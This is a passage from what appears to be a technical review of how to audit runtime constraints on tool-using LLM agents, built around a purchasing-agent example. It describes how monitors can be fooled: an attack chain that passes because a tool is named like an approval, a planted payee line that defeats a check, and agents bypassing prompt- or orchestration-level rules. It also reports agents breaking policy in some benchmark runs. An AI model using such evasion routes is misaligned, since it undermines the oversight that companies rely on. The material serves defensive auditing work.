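- The fact depends on a person's judgement, such as whether a supplier's explanation was satisfactory.
- The fact lies in the future. A manager may still have time to answer.
- Another system holds the fact. In case C, this would be the supplier register.
- The log lacks the whole event, as with the €48,000 order in case E.

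The first reason limits automation. Garg and colleagues estimate that their algorithm could settle every basic fact in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting information, and at least 80% of the basic facts in another 24. People would have to supply more of the answers for the other 43. A company can reduce the share that people must supply by writing its constraints in terms of recorded facts, such as "the governance team approved the supplier", but somebody still has to make the judgement.

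The method assumes that new evidence can settle unknown facts but never reverse a fact already established as true or false. Real logs can conflict, however. If the harness recorded an order for €48,000 and the purchasing system recorded €84,000, the order could be below the approval threshold in one log and above it in the other. The auditor has to decide which log takes priority for which fact before seeing the verdicts, so that convenience doesn't influence the choice. Otherwise, the auditor has to treat the amount as unknown until somebody finds the invoice.

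Delays cause a related problem. If a manager's approval reaches the audit log an hour after the order does, a checker that assumes records arrive in sequence will report a false violation. Recording when each event happened lets the checker restore the sequence. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a way to check timed rules when messages arrive late, out of order or not at all.

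An obligation can also be open when no data is missing, because a later step may still satisfy it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checks agents' tool calls against rules such as "every trigger must eventually get its response". While a trigger has no response, the checker keeps the rule active. If the run ends without the response, the verdict becomes a failure. Waiting therefore settles a pending obligation, unlike an undecidable one. The paper treats the trace as complete once the run ends. If a log may have lost records, a missing response at the end would be undecidable unless the auditor could rule out a lost record.

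### What recorded agent runs contain

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how far existing traces support this kind of checking. It uses only runs that other researchers had already published, and analyses them with MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules about earlier events, the data in those events and the time between them. Most of the runs come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office and banking tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks, each made up of tool calls that look harmless individually.

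Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and devices. In MonPoly's logic, the first rule is broken when

$$\text{destructive}(a) \land \neg \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". A script assigned tool calls to these types, and identified approvals, by looking for words in the tools' names. One STAC attack consists of a database search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The monitor did not flag it, because the script counted the third call as an approval, although a name alone doesn't establish that a person agreed to anything.

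On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, they flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%). The 29.3% comes from AgentDojo alone, since STAC has no harmless runs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the figure correctly but puts it beside the result for attack chains, so a reader could assume that it covers both benchmarks. The rate also varies a lot by task. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 19 of 24 harmless runs, presumably because a banking assistant's normal work involves moving money.

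Kekatos and colleagues blame the traces for most of these false alarms. They counted the share of runs or records in which each field was available, and included a third collection, R-Judge, which has 571 labelled records of agents' behaviour:

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
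| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the condition "no earlier approval" is always true and the rules flag every risky type of action, as a simple list of forbidden words would. The monitor could only flag or pass a run, so it treated the lack of an approval in the trace as proof that nobody had approved.

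In AgentDojo, however, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so there were no later approvals for better logging to record. One could also argue that a user who asks an agent to pay a bill has already approved the payment, in which case the rule is also at fault. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave permission in words before the change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools was an approval tool, so an auditor with only the tool calls would have missed all of these approvals.

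Without real timestamps, a class of constraints can't be checked, as expected from Proposition 1. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to demonstrate timed rules. One rule allows a data export only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge are research benchmarks that were not designed to test such rules, so we can't infer from their gaps how often companies' own logs lack times or approvals.

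One extra field reduced false alarms in the banking tasks. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. When the rule could also check whether the payee had appeared in earlier account data, it caught 70.0% and flagged 24.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs for this model, but Kekatos and colleagues found that the share of harmless runs flagged fell in 20 of 22 sets of runs from different models and rose in none.

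The field must also come from a reliable source. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that imitated a payee entry, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the answer to a lookup the agent had made, and none of those runs passed. In case C, the supplier's date should therefore come from the register's answer, and an email in which the supplier claims to be a long-standing customer shouldn't replace it.

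Their script also made mistakes that could easily occur in a real audit. It originally searched for "ack" to identify acknowledgements, but this also matched the names of tools for adding and removing users in Slack. Those calls then counted as approvals and stopped the monitor from flagging anything later in the same run. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this error and a similar one, which raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected script assigned the right type to 47 of 54 tools that they had labelled by hand. An auditor who decides which constraints apply by matching tool names should expect similar errors, each of which can remove a constraint from the list without warning.

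Kekatos and colleagues propose a format with twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. An auditor could recompute many constraints from these fields. Unlike Besanson's format, however, this one has no field for the constraints that the harness checked. An auditor needs both the event fields and the record of checks, because recomputing the constraints establishes whether the order was allowed, while the harness's entry is evidence that the check took place. Even with both, case C would be decidable only if the "state before" included the supplier's date.

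### Comparing log formats

Shah and Kathrotia compared log formats. They argue that many failures happen when the harness moves information, for example when it summarises a long conversation, saves to memory or restores an earlier state. Their format has a record for each of eight kinds of such transfer, including tool calls. It covers where information came from, what changed, which approval authorised an action and how many times the agent has used that approval.

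Auditors need these extra records because some constraints never appear in the specification. A user may tell the purchasing agent halfway through a run not to buy from a certain supplier. If the harness drops that instruction from a summary, the agent may order from that supplier, and an auditor who has only the specification and the tool calls won't know there was a constraint to check. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which methods for shortening conversations kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

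The test used 240 controlled runs. Half were harmless, and half contained one of six types of fault, with 20 runs of each type. The faults included a dropped user constraint, an approval that the agent used again after a rollback, and a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions.

| Log format | Faulty runs detected (recall) | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style entries | 23.3% | 35.0% |
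| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Full format, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% |
| Full format, all checks | 98.3% | 0% |

The OpenTelemetry-style percentages correspond to 28 correct detections and 42 false alarms, so only 40% of the flags were right. Half of the runs were faulty, so flagging runs at random would have been right about half the time. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the false alarms to the lack of lasting approval records, which led the checker to flag privileged actions that someone had approved. The AgentDojo runs had much the same problem. A checker that could return "undecidable" would have avoided many of these errors but left more runs unresolved.

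The log of tool calls produced no false alarms but missed most of the faults. For example, suppose a manager approves one order for €62,000, and the agent places it, restores an earlier state, and places it again under the same approval. In the log of tool calls, both orders appear approved. The full format records how often the agent has used each approval, so it shows that the second order reused one.

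Most of the improvement came from checks that need no language model, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary. Shah and Kathrotia report that these checks missed only cases where a summary kept the identifiers but lost a constraint's meaning by paraphrasing it. They also removed groups of fields from the full format and report how often the checker still traced a fault to the right step. That rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between pieces of information, to 65.0% without the approval and server-state fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. They do not report how removing these fields affected recall.

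The 98.3% deserves a good deal of caution, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the format and the faults, and the faults match the failures that the format's fields are meant to expose. A test with faults chosen by somebody else, or with failures from live systems, would probably give a lower figure, and they acknowledge that their format needs testing on live workloads. The weakness of the simpler formats is more believable, because Proposition 1 implies that nobody can settle questions about approvals from a log without approval fields. Overhead doesn't seem to be a serious objection to the fuller format, since the checks that need no model took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds per transfer and a record averaged 524 bytes.

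OpenTelemetry's current conventions leave out a tool call's arguments and results unless a developer turns them on. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the entries include times and the role of the component involved, but they also leave out how far a source can be trusted, which user constraints a summary dropped, and how often an agent has used an approval.

For the purchasing agent, these defaults would make all three constraints undecidable for every order, because the log would contain neither the amount nor the supplier. With arguments and results turned on, an auditor could add up the spending over 24 hours, provided every order had an entry. The supplier rule would be decidable whenever the agent had looked up the supplier's date. The approval rule would be decidable for orders below €50,000, but a developer would have to add an approval field to make it decidable for larger ones.

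## Was each constraint checked at the right point?

A harness may run its tests too late even if the record contains every constraint that applied to a call and all the values an auditor needs to repeat each test. If it tests whether an order needed approval only after the supplier has accepted the order, it can only record the violation. Besanson's placement check therefore compares the enforcement point of each test with the class of the constraint.

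### Matching constraints to enforcement points

Besanson defines four enforcement points. The pre-action gate runs after the model proposes a call and before the harness sends it, so its tests can use only the current state and the proposed call. The action-time monitor runs alongside the tool and can interrupt it, for example when costs build up. The post-action auditor runs after the call finishes and before the agent's next step. It can compare the state before and after the call but can't prevent the call. The escalation router sends a flagged call to a person and returns the decision. It has no tests of its own, so an escalation constraint needs one of the other three points to trigger it.

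| Class | Enforcement point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Before the action, or during it if the tool streams its output | The harness must find a violation while it can still stop the call |
| Soft | During or after the action | The penalty depends on what the call did or cost |
| Escalation | Before the action if the proposed call triggers the rule; after it if the result does | A person must decide before the call goes out, or before the agent acts on the result |

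Besanson rules out checking a hard constraint after the action if the harness can test it beforehand, but allows a later check for soft constraints. The harness has every figure it needs to test the spending cap before an order goes out, but Besanson places that check after the action because the response is to slow down later orders. Suppose the cap is €500,000, spending stands at €440,000, and a manager approves an order for €100,000. The harness slows the agent down only after the order has gone through and brought the total to €540,000. The trace matches the specification, but the company is €40,000 over its cap. If the company meant €500,000 as a limit, it should have declared the constraint hard and placed the check before the action.

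### Prompts, code, tools and outside systems

The enforcement point is when the check runs. A separate question is which part of the system runs it, and Besanson ranks four possible layers from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the prompt, where the constraint is an instruction to the model. Next is the orchestration code, the part of the harness that plans and sends calls, which an agent can bypass if it finds another route to the tool. A check inside the tool itself is stronger because every route to that tool meets it. The strongest layer is a system outside the agent's process, such as a gateway or a permission service. (Besanson's own specification mixes up the two questions: the rule on suppliers' identity checks has "tool_layer" in the field where the other rules have an enforcement point.)

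If a model ignores or misreads an instruction to ask a manager before spending €50,000, no code stops the order. Labelling the instruction a pre-action check would therefore be careless, even though it is in place before the action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) say in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes bad runs less likely but doesn't rule any out. A prompt also produces no evaluation for the harness to record. At most, the trace might contain the model's own statement that it had considered the rule.

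In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break rules given only as text. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that gives the agent a written policy. They translated the enforceable parts of the policy into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In 1,390 runs without a guard, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, spread over 28 runs. When a program tested each call against the same policy before sending it, no forbidden call went through.

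The guard only slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. They completed 72.7% without it, 70.9% when each refusal included the broken rule and a hint, and 68.9% with a bare refusal. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. Larger models would probably break fewer rules, but these agents broke rules in 28 of 1,390 runs, about 2%, and a hard constraint allows no violations.

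Stronger layers often have less information. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes checks at the network boundary, on the reasoning that most actions with outside effects eventually need an outbound request. A network gateway could catch an order from a script that bypasses the harness, but it probably wouldn't have the date the company first saw the supplier. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on single calls from checks on a run's history, which work only for the calls the monitor observes. Confining the agent's processes can cover routes that both miss. For a large order, it makes sense to test the amount in the harness and again in the purchasing system.

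### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any check on the run so far, wherever the company places it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out the limits for a monitor that observes one run step by step and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. If a run $\tau$ breaks a safety property $P$, there is a point in the run after which nothing can repair the damage:

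$$\tau \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \sigma:\ \tau_{\le i}\,\sigma \notin P$$

Here $\tau_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run, and $\sigma$ is any possible continuation. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file, and it can stop the first message sent after a read.

"No order of €50,000 or more without an earlier approval" is a safety property, so a pre-action gate can enforce it. "Every supplier is eventually paid" is not, because the payment may still come however long a supplier has waited. A 30-day deadline gives the violation a definite date, but halting the agent on day 30 doesn't make the payment. Schneider's result also excludes rules that depend on comparing runs. To establish that an agent's emails reveal nothing about a confidential price, for example, an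 auditor would have to know what the agent would have written if the price had been different. Calling the payment or confidentiality rule "hard" doesn't make it enforceable. Besanson's requirement that a harness can decide a hard constraint from the state and the call is a practical way to exclude such rules.

A monitor that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the run. *Edit Automata* (2005), by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, studies these monitors, which it calls edit automata. Suppose each order must have a matching budget entry, and the agent always places the order first. An order alone breaks the rule, so a monitor that can only halt would have to stop every purchase. An edit automaton can hold the order back until the agent makes the budget entry, then release both.

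Suspending an order while a manager decides works in the same way. This has limits with agents, though, because an agent often needs the result of one call to choose the next. If the harness holds back a supplier lookup, the agent can't carry on as if it had the answer. Similarly, if the agent needs the order number to make the budget entry, it can't make the entry while the order is suspended.

### Policies that depend on the whole path

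Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations companies care about most are often combinations of permitted steps. An agent may read confidential bids and may email suppliers, but it shouldn't do one after the other. They define a policy $j$ as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is the path so far, $s^*$ is the proposed next step, and $\Sigma$ is a store of facts shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can't distinguish an email sent after reading the bids from any other email.

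One of their examples scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If the highest level so far is 3 on a scale of 5, the score is 0.6. To combine several policies, they calculate

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.49, which might block a step that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues call $v_i$ the probability that the step breaks at least one policy, but this is true only if violations of the policies are independent, and they probably aren't when the policies react to the same email. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the scores in the implementation they describe are severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against actual violations.

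Kaptein and colleagues' approach is closer to Besanson's than the notation makes it look. Besanson's tests use the current state, which can include facts about the past, such as the 24-hour total. Kaptein and colleagues recommend compressing the path into a few such values, because rereading thousands of steps before every call would be slow. But their approach makes it easier to write rules about sequences. In case F, a rule that checks each order separately passes both €40,000 orders, while a path policy could add up the orders that follow a refusal.

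Path policies also make placement harder to audit, because a check can run at the right moment but use out-of-date facts. Suppose a company has made its €500,000 spending cap a hard limit, and two agents each propose a €40,000 order when spending stands at €440,000. If both checks read the total before either order goes out, each calculates €480,000 and passes. Spending then reaches €520,000, even though both checks are correctly labelled "before". Sankar and colleagues deal with this by reserving an action's share of any quota before the tool runs, so later checks count calls still in progress.

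Stored verdicts can also go out of date. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a system that supplies agents with memory and safety checks, intercepts each tool call before it runs. If it has already evaluated the same tool with the same arguments, it can return the earlier verdict in under 5 milliseconds. The earlier verdict remains valid for a rule that limits the amount of one order, but a spending cap needs a fresh check because the first order changed the total. A designer therefore has to keep such rules out of the cache or clear it after each purchase. The auditor needs to know when the verdict was evaluated and what state was used, as well as when the harness looked it up.

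### An approval that arrived after the order

Besanson's checker reads the enforcement point from the record, where it is only a label that the harness wrote. A developer has to add a field for this label to the sample trace format, and the easiest way to fill it is to copy the value from the specification. The label would then read "before" on every order, whatever the harness had done.

In case B, the agent placed an order for €62,000 and the approval came later. Suppose the auditor collects these times:

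| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Harness | Approval rule tested and triggered; label reads "before" |
| 14:02:06 | Purchasing system | Order created |
| 14:09:30 | Approval system | Manager approves the order |

This order broke the rule because it went out 7 minutes and 24 seconds before the manager approved it, even though the approval falls within the 10-minute limit. A checker that looks only for the label and an approval would pass it. The manager's later approval may affect how the company treats the incident, but it can't have controlled the purchase.

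The label is accurate for these times, because the harness ran the test before the order and then did not wait for an answer. If the harness had run the test at 14:02:20, the label would be false and the placement would be wrong. An auditor who has only the times of the order and the approval can tell that the order broke the rule, but not which fault caused it.

The three times come from different systems, so the auditor also has to allow for differences between their clocks. If the clocks agree to within two seconds, a gap of seven minutes is enough to establish the sequence, but a gap of one second is not. The auditor should also make sure that the times are those of the events themselves, not of when they were recorded. Besanson's loop writes its record after the call returns, so the time of writing will be later than the order even in a perfect run.

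An approval number would be better evidence of the sequence than any timestamp. If the purchasing system refuses large orders without a valid number, and the approval system issues the number only when a manager agrees, then any large order that was accepted must have been approved first.

The verdict also depends on how the company classified the rule. Besanson's table allows escalation checks after the action when its result triggers the rule. Suppose the harness in case B had correctly recorded "after". The order would pass under Besanson's formal definition, which requires only that the enforcement point suit the class. It would fail under Besanson's conformance rules, which require evaluation at the declared point, and for this rule that is before the action. In the simulation, where the same €50,000 rule is hard, a check after the order fails under both. An auditor should use the stricter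 comparison and find out who chose the class.

### Changed orders and missing data

A check before an action is useful only if it covers the action the agent then takes. Suppose a manager approves an order for €62,000 and the agent sends one for €68,000. The timestamps are in the right sequence, but nobody approved the €68,000 order.

When the manager changes an order, Besanson's loop sends it back to the start of the pre-action checks and runs them all again. If the manager cuts an €80,000 order to €60,000, the approval rule triggers a second time and the manager has to confirm the new version, but an order cut to €45,000 can go ahead without another approval. If the manager switches to a new supplier, the first-time supplier rule triggers.

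Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments, the state of the relevant data and the details shown to the user. The agent can use each confirmation only once. Approval for a €62,000 order would therefore not cover a €68,000 order or a repeat of the same order. An order for €62,000 from a new supplier needs a manager's approval and a supplier review, which can take up to four hours. If the budget that the manager relied on were spent in that time, the approval would no longer be valid. The guarantee doesn't cover how the system obtains the confirmation. In the τ²-bench runs, another model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

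An auditor can check whether an order changed after approval by comparing the approved order, field by field, with the one the purchasing system received. If the record contains only "approved: yes", the auditor cannot tell whether the order changed.

Delegation causes a different problem. Suppose the main agent can read the supplier register, and it asks a sub-agent that can't to buy some office chairs. The rule on first-time suppliers still applies to the order, but the sub-agent doesn't have the dates it needs to run the test. For a constraint $c$ declared at depth $i$ in the chain of agents, and an action at depth $j$, Besanson has the harness evaluate it at depth

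$$j' = \max\{k \in [i,j] : c \text{ is decidable at depth } k\}$$

Among the agents with enough information to decide whether an action meets a constraint, the one closest to the action should check it. Besanson prefers the closest agent because its information is likely the most recent. If only the main agent can check the constraint, it must do so before delegating.

Here, neither agent can decide the constraint alone, although the formula assumes that the agent at depth $i$ always can. Only the main agent has the dates, and it doesn't know which supplier the sub-agent will choose. To fix this, the main agent could pass down a list of established suppliers, or the sub-agent could send its proposed order back for checking. If the record shows only that the main agent "checked the supplier rule" before delegating, the auditor should ask which supplier it checked.

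For soft constraints that the sub-agent can't evaluate, Besanson has the main agent run the check after the sub-agent returns. By then the sub-agent may have placed 20 orders, and it's too late to slow it down after each one.

### Simulating early and late checks

Besanson compared five ways of placing checks in a simulated purchasing task. Each run had 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900, and each order had a 13.5% chance of involving a first-time supplier. The simulated agent's only objective was to place as much spending as possible, which gave it a reason to break the rules. Besanson ran each arrangement with 50 random seeds:

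- Audit afterwards: the system checks constraints only after the orders have gone through.
- Output filter: a filter reads the agent's text, and Besanson assumed that it catches 25% of large orders.
- Workflow rules: fixed code tests for large orders before they go out.
- Policy engine: a general-purpose rule engine tests for large orders and new suppliers beforehand, but has no response to overspending.
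- *SARC*: the harness tests for large orders and new suppliers beforehand, and slows the agent down when spending passes €475,000.

These are the averages per run, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Arrangement | Large orders in breach | Spending overages | New suppliers without review | Referrals to a person | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 ± 1.4 | 949.8 ± 2.9 | 132.3 ± 2.4 | 0 | 0 ms |
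| Output filter | 19.4 ± 1.1 | 947.4 ± 3.7 | 132.7 ± 2.3 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 ± 2.3 | 129.0 ± 2.6 | 0 | 12 ms |
| Policy engine | 0 | 937.1 ± 2.1 | 0 | 133.8 ± 2.5 | 15 ms |
| *SARC* | 0 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | 0 | 160.2 ± 3.3 | 21 ms |

Most of these results follow from the set-up. Three arrangements have an exact test for large orders that always runs in time, so none of them lets a large order through. The filter misses roughly three quarters of large orders because Besanson assumed that it would. Besanson also chose the delays to reflect the expected ranking, rather than measuring them on a real system.

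The 89.5% fall in spending overages, from 937.1 with the policy engine to 98.8 with *SARC*, needs the most care because Besanson gave only *SARC* a throttling response. Besanson acknowledges that a policy engine with the same response in the same place would be expected to do about as well. The comparison unsurprisingly shows that throttling reduces overspending, but it doesn't isolate the effect of placement. To do that, Besanson would have had to give both systems the same response and run the check at different points.

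The simulated spending was also extreme. The average order in Besanson's distribution is about €10,100, so spending would reach €475,000 after roughly 47 orders. If the orders come quickly, nearly all of the remaining 950 count as overages, which is close to the result for four of the arrangements. Besanson doesn't report how many orders the throttling delayed or prevented, so we can't weigh the reduction against lost or late purchases.

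According to the referrals column, *SARC* made about 26 more referrals per run than the policy engine, almost exactly the number of large orders. *SARC* therefore seems to have sent large orders to a person, as an escalation constraint would, although Besanson calls the €50,000 rule hard in the simulation. The text describes the response as "block-or-escalate", and an auditor would need to know which of the two to expect.

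Besanson also tested what happens when the checks themselves fail. In some runs, the test missed a share of the large orders (false negatives). In others, the harness sometimes failed to enforce the result. The table gives the average number of large orders per run that got through:

| False negatives | No enforcement failures | 1% failures | 5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
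| 1% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| 5% | 1.32 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.52 | 2.78 | 3.66 |

A simple formula reproduces these numbers fairly well. If $N$ is the number of large orders, $\epsilon_{\text{pred}}$ is the false-negative rate and $\epsilon_{\text{exec}}$ is the rate of enforcement failures, the expected number of violations is

$$V = N\,[1-(1-\epsilon_{\text{pred}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{exec}})]$$

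With $N = 26.8$, the formula gives 3.9 for the worst combination, compared with 3.66 in the simulation, and it falls within Besanson's confidence interval in every cell. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks rather than on the number of opportunities for violations, but $N$ multiplies the whole expression and the sweep never varied it. At the same error rates, a company with twice as many large orders should expect twice as many to get through. Early checks are still valuable because they reduce violations to a small fraction of the opportunities.

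The placement check wouldn't find the false negatives either, so an auditor would have to repeat each test with the recorded amount.

### Which points real systems expose

A specification can require a check at a point where the agent's software has no place to attach one. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides an agent's loop into seven points at which a system could intervene, and describes which of them current software makes available:

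| Point | What a check could examine | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The intended sequence of steps | Rare |
| Context retrieval | Which documents the agent may consult | Inconsistent |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent may use this tool | Inconsistent |
| Argument generation | The values in the proposed call | Inconsistent |
| Action commit | The complete call, just before it takes effect | Universal |
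| Output return | The tool's response | Not stated |
| Audit emission | Whether the record is complete | Not stated |

Tallam does not survey individual products, so the last column is an informed judgement. That judgement is plausible because every tool call must pass through code that runs the tool. Software that offers only this point covers one of the seven points, but that is enough for all the purchasing agent's pre-action rules, which need only the complete call and some stored facts. A rule against planning to split an order would need access to the plan. None of the seven points occurs while a tool is running, so Besanson's action-time monitor needs support from the tool itself.

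Sometimes a constraint cannot be checked before the action. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company using another firm's agent may receive only its logs. The company can then detect violations but not prevent them. If its trace contains "before" labels, the auditor should ask whose software ran those checks.

Nian and colleagues' interception layer, Aegis, works with 14 agent frameworks. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay stayed below 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, so the delays Besanson assumed are at least realistic.

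The 48 attacks are a small, hand-picked set. Even if they had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Published scores for other systems are lower. *AgentTrust* (2026), which also intercepts calls before they run, reached the right verdict in 95.0% of its own 300 scenarios. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks on two benchmarks while allowing 95.1% of harmless runs. The systems can't be ranked on these figures, because the tests differ and some count calls while others count whole runs.

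That difference in units matters for Aegis's false alarms. At a rate of 1.2%, or six calls in 500, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls in a run has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Each false alarm either stops legitimate work or gives a person another request to review.

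## Did the declared response follow when a constraint fired?

In case B, the €62,000 order can pass the placement check, because the harness tested it at the right point and only then failed to wait for an answer. Besanson's response check concerns what the harness did after the test. For every constraint $c$ that fired on call $i$, the recorded response must equal the declared one:

$$\text{resp}_{\text{recorded}}(i,c) = \text{resp}_{\text{declared}}(c)$$

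For a hard constraint, the declared response is to block the call or abort the run. For a soft one, the harness logs the event, slows the agent down (throttling) or applies a penalty to the agent's objective. For an escalation constraint, it suspends the call until a person decides whether to allow it.

### Deciding on a response and carrying it out

Besanson's sample trace format has a single field for the response taken, which isn't enough to record every step of the approval rule. Under the declared response, the harness suspends a large order, asks a procurement manager, and then proceeds with, changes or denies the order depending on the answer. If the manager doesn't answer within 10 minutes, the harness denies the order. If the field contains only "suspend and route", it matches the declaration whatever happened afterwards. In case B the harness did ask a manager, so the order could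 pass the response check too.

A harness can decide on a response without carrying it out, and it can carry one out to no effect. An auditor needs different evidence for each:

| Response | Evidence of the decision | Evidence that the harness carried it out | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Entry naming the constraint | No call sent to the tool | No order in the purchasing system |
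| Log | Entry naming the constraint | The values that triggered it | The entry is still there at the audit |
| Throttle | The calculated delay | Time between one order and the next | Slower spending |
| Escalate | Request to a reviewer | The call stayed on hold until the ruling | The outcome matches the ruling |
| Abort | Entry naming the constraint | No further calls in the run | No sub-agent or queued job carried on |

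Case B has the evidence of a decision to escalate, but the purchasing system's log shows that the harness never held the order.

The spending cap has the opposite problem. Besanson's sample specification sets the delay before the next order, in seconds, at

$$\exp\left(\min\left(\frac{\text{overage}}{50{,}000},\,5\right)\right)$$

An overage of €40,000 delays the next order by 2.2 seconds, and the delay never exceeds 148 seconds, however large the overage. An agent that waits 148 seconds between orders can still place about 580 a day. At the average order size in Besanson's simulation, about €10,100, that comes to €5.9 million a day against a cap of €500,000. Every record would still pass, because the harness would have throttled every order as declared.

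Even "block" can mean more than one thing. *AgentLTL* compares three settings on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In the baseline, the harness doesn't intervene. In "block-and-warn", it blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. In "soft-block", it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, and agents rarely repeated a blocked call unchanged. Soft-block was the worst setting for four models, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended.

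Block-and-warn seems a reasonable response when an agent does the steps of a routine task in the wrong order. It would be a mistake for a hard constraint, since the trace could contain an accurate "blocked" entry followed by the forbidden action. The specification should declare what happens on a second attempt, and the auditor should check for one after every block.

### Refusals, retries and approvals as separate events

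Besanson's pseudocode leaves no record of an order that a manager denies, which undermines the response check in particular. Auditors most want to confirm refusals, but the check would find no denials to test and would therefore report no discrepancies.

If nobody answers a request before the timeout, the loop in the pseudocode aborts the whole run, whereas the specification says only to deny the order. The abort function receives the trace, so it could add a final entry, but the pseudocode doesn't include one. A strict auditor would report the mismatch between "deny" and "abort", which matters in practice because one unanswered request would stop all the agent's other purchases.

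A manager's changes can also disappear from the trace. If a manager cuts an €80,000 order to €45,000, the new version no longer triggers the approval rule. Unless the harness kept the events from the first pass, the trace contains an ordinary €45,000 order and no sign that a person intervened.

The remedy is to write a separate entry for each event: the agent proposed the order, a constraint fired, the harness suspended the call, a reviewer received the request, the reviewer ruled, the harness sent the call, and the tool returned a result. Each entry needs its own timestamp and an identifier that links it to the others. This is practical, since Aegis, the interception layer that Nian and colleagues describe, already records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as distinct states.

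Separate entries also let the auditor interpret repeated attempts. If only the second of two attempts at a €62,000 order succeeded, the agent may have resent the order after a network failure, corrected it after a manager refused it, or taken the same order to a different manager.

### Measuring missing phases

Nian and colleagues have two measures for this kind of gap. They divide a run into segments, each a series of consecutive steps in the same phase, such as planning or waiting for approval. A segment counts as observed if an auditor can infer from the record that it happened and which phase it was. Lifecycle Phase Coverage (LPC) is the share of segments observed, and Gap Burden (GB) is the total size of the missing ones:

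$$\mathrm{LPC} = \frac{|\{I_\ell \in \mathcal{I}(X) : I_\ell \text{ is observed}\}|}{|\mathcal{I}(X)|} \qquad \mathrm{GB} = \sum_{I_\ell \text{ not observed}} |I_\ell|$$

Here $\mathcal{I}(X)$ is the set of segments in run $X$, and $|I_\ell|$ is the size of a segment in steps or in time. Each deployment has to use one unit throughout.

Suppose a manager refuses a large order, the agent revises it, and a manager approves the new version:

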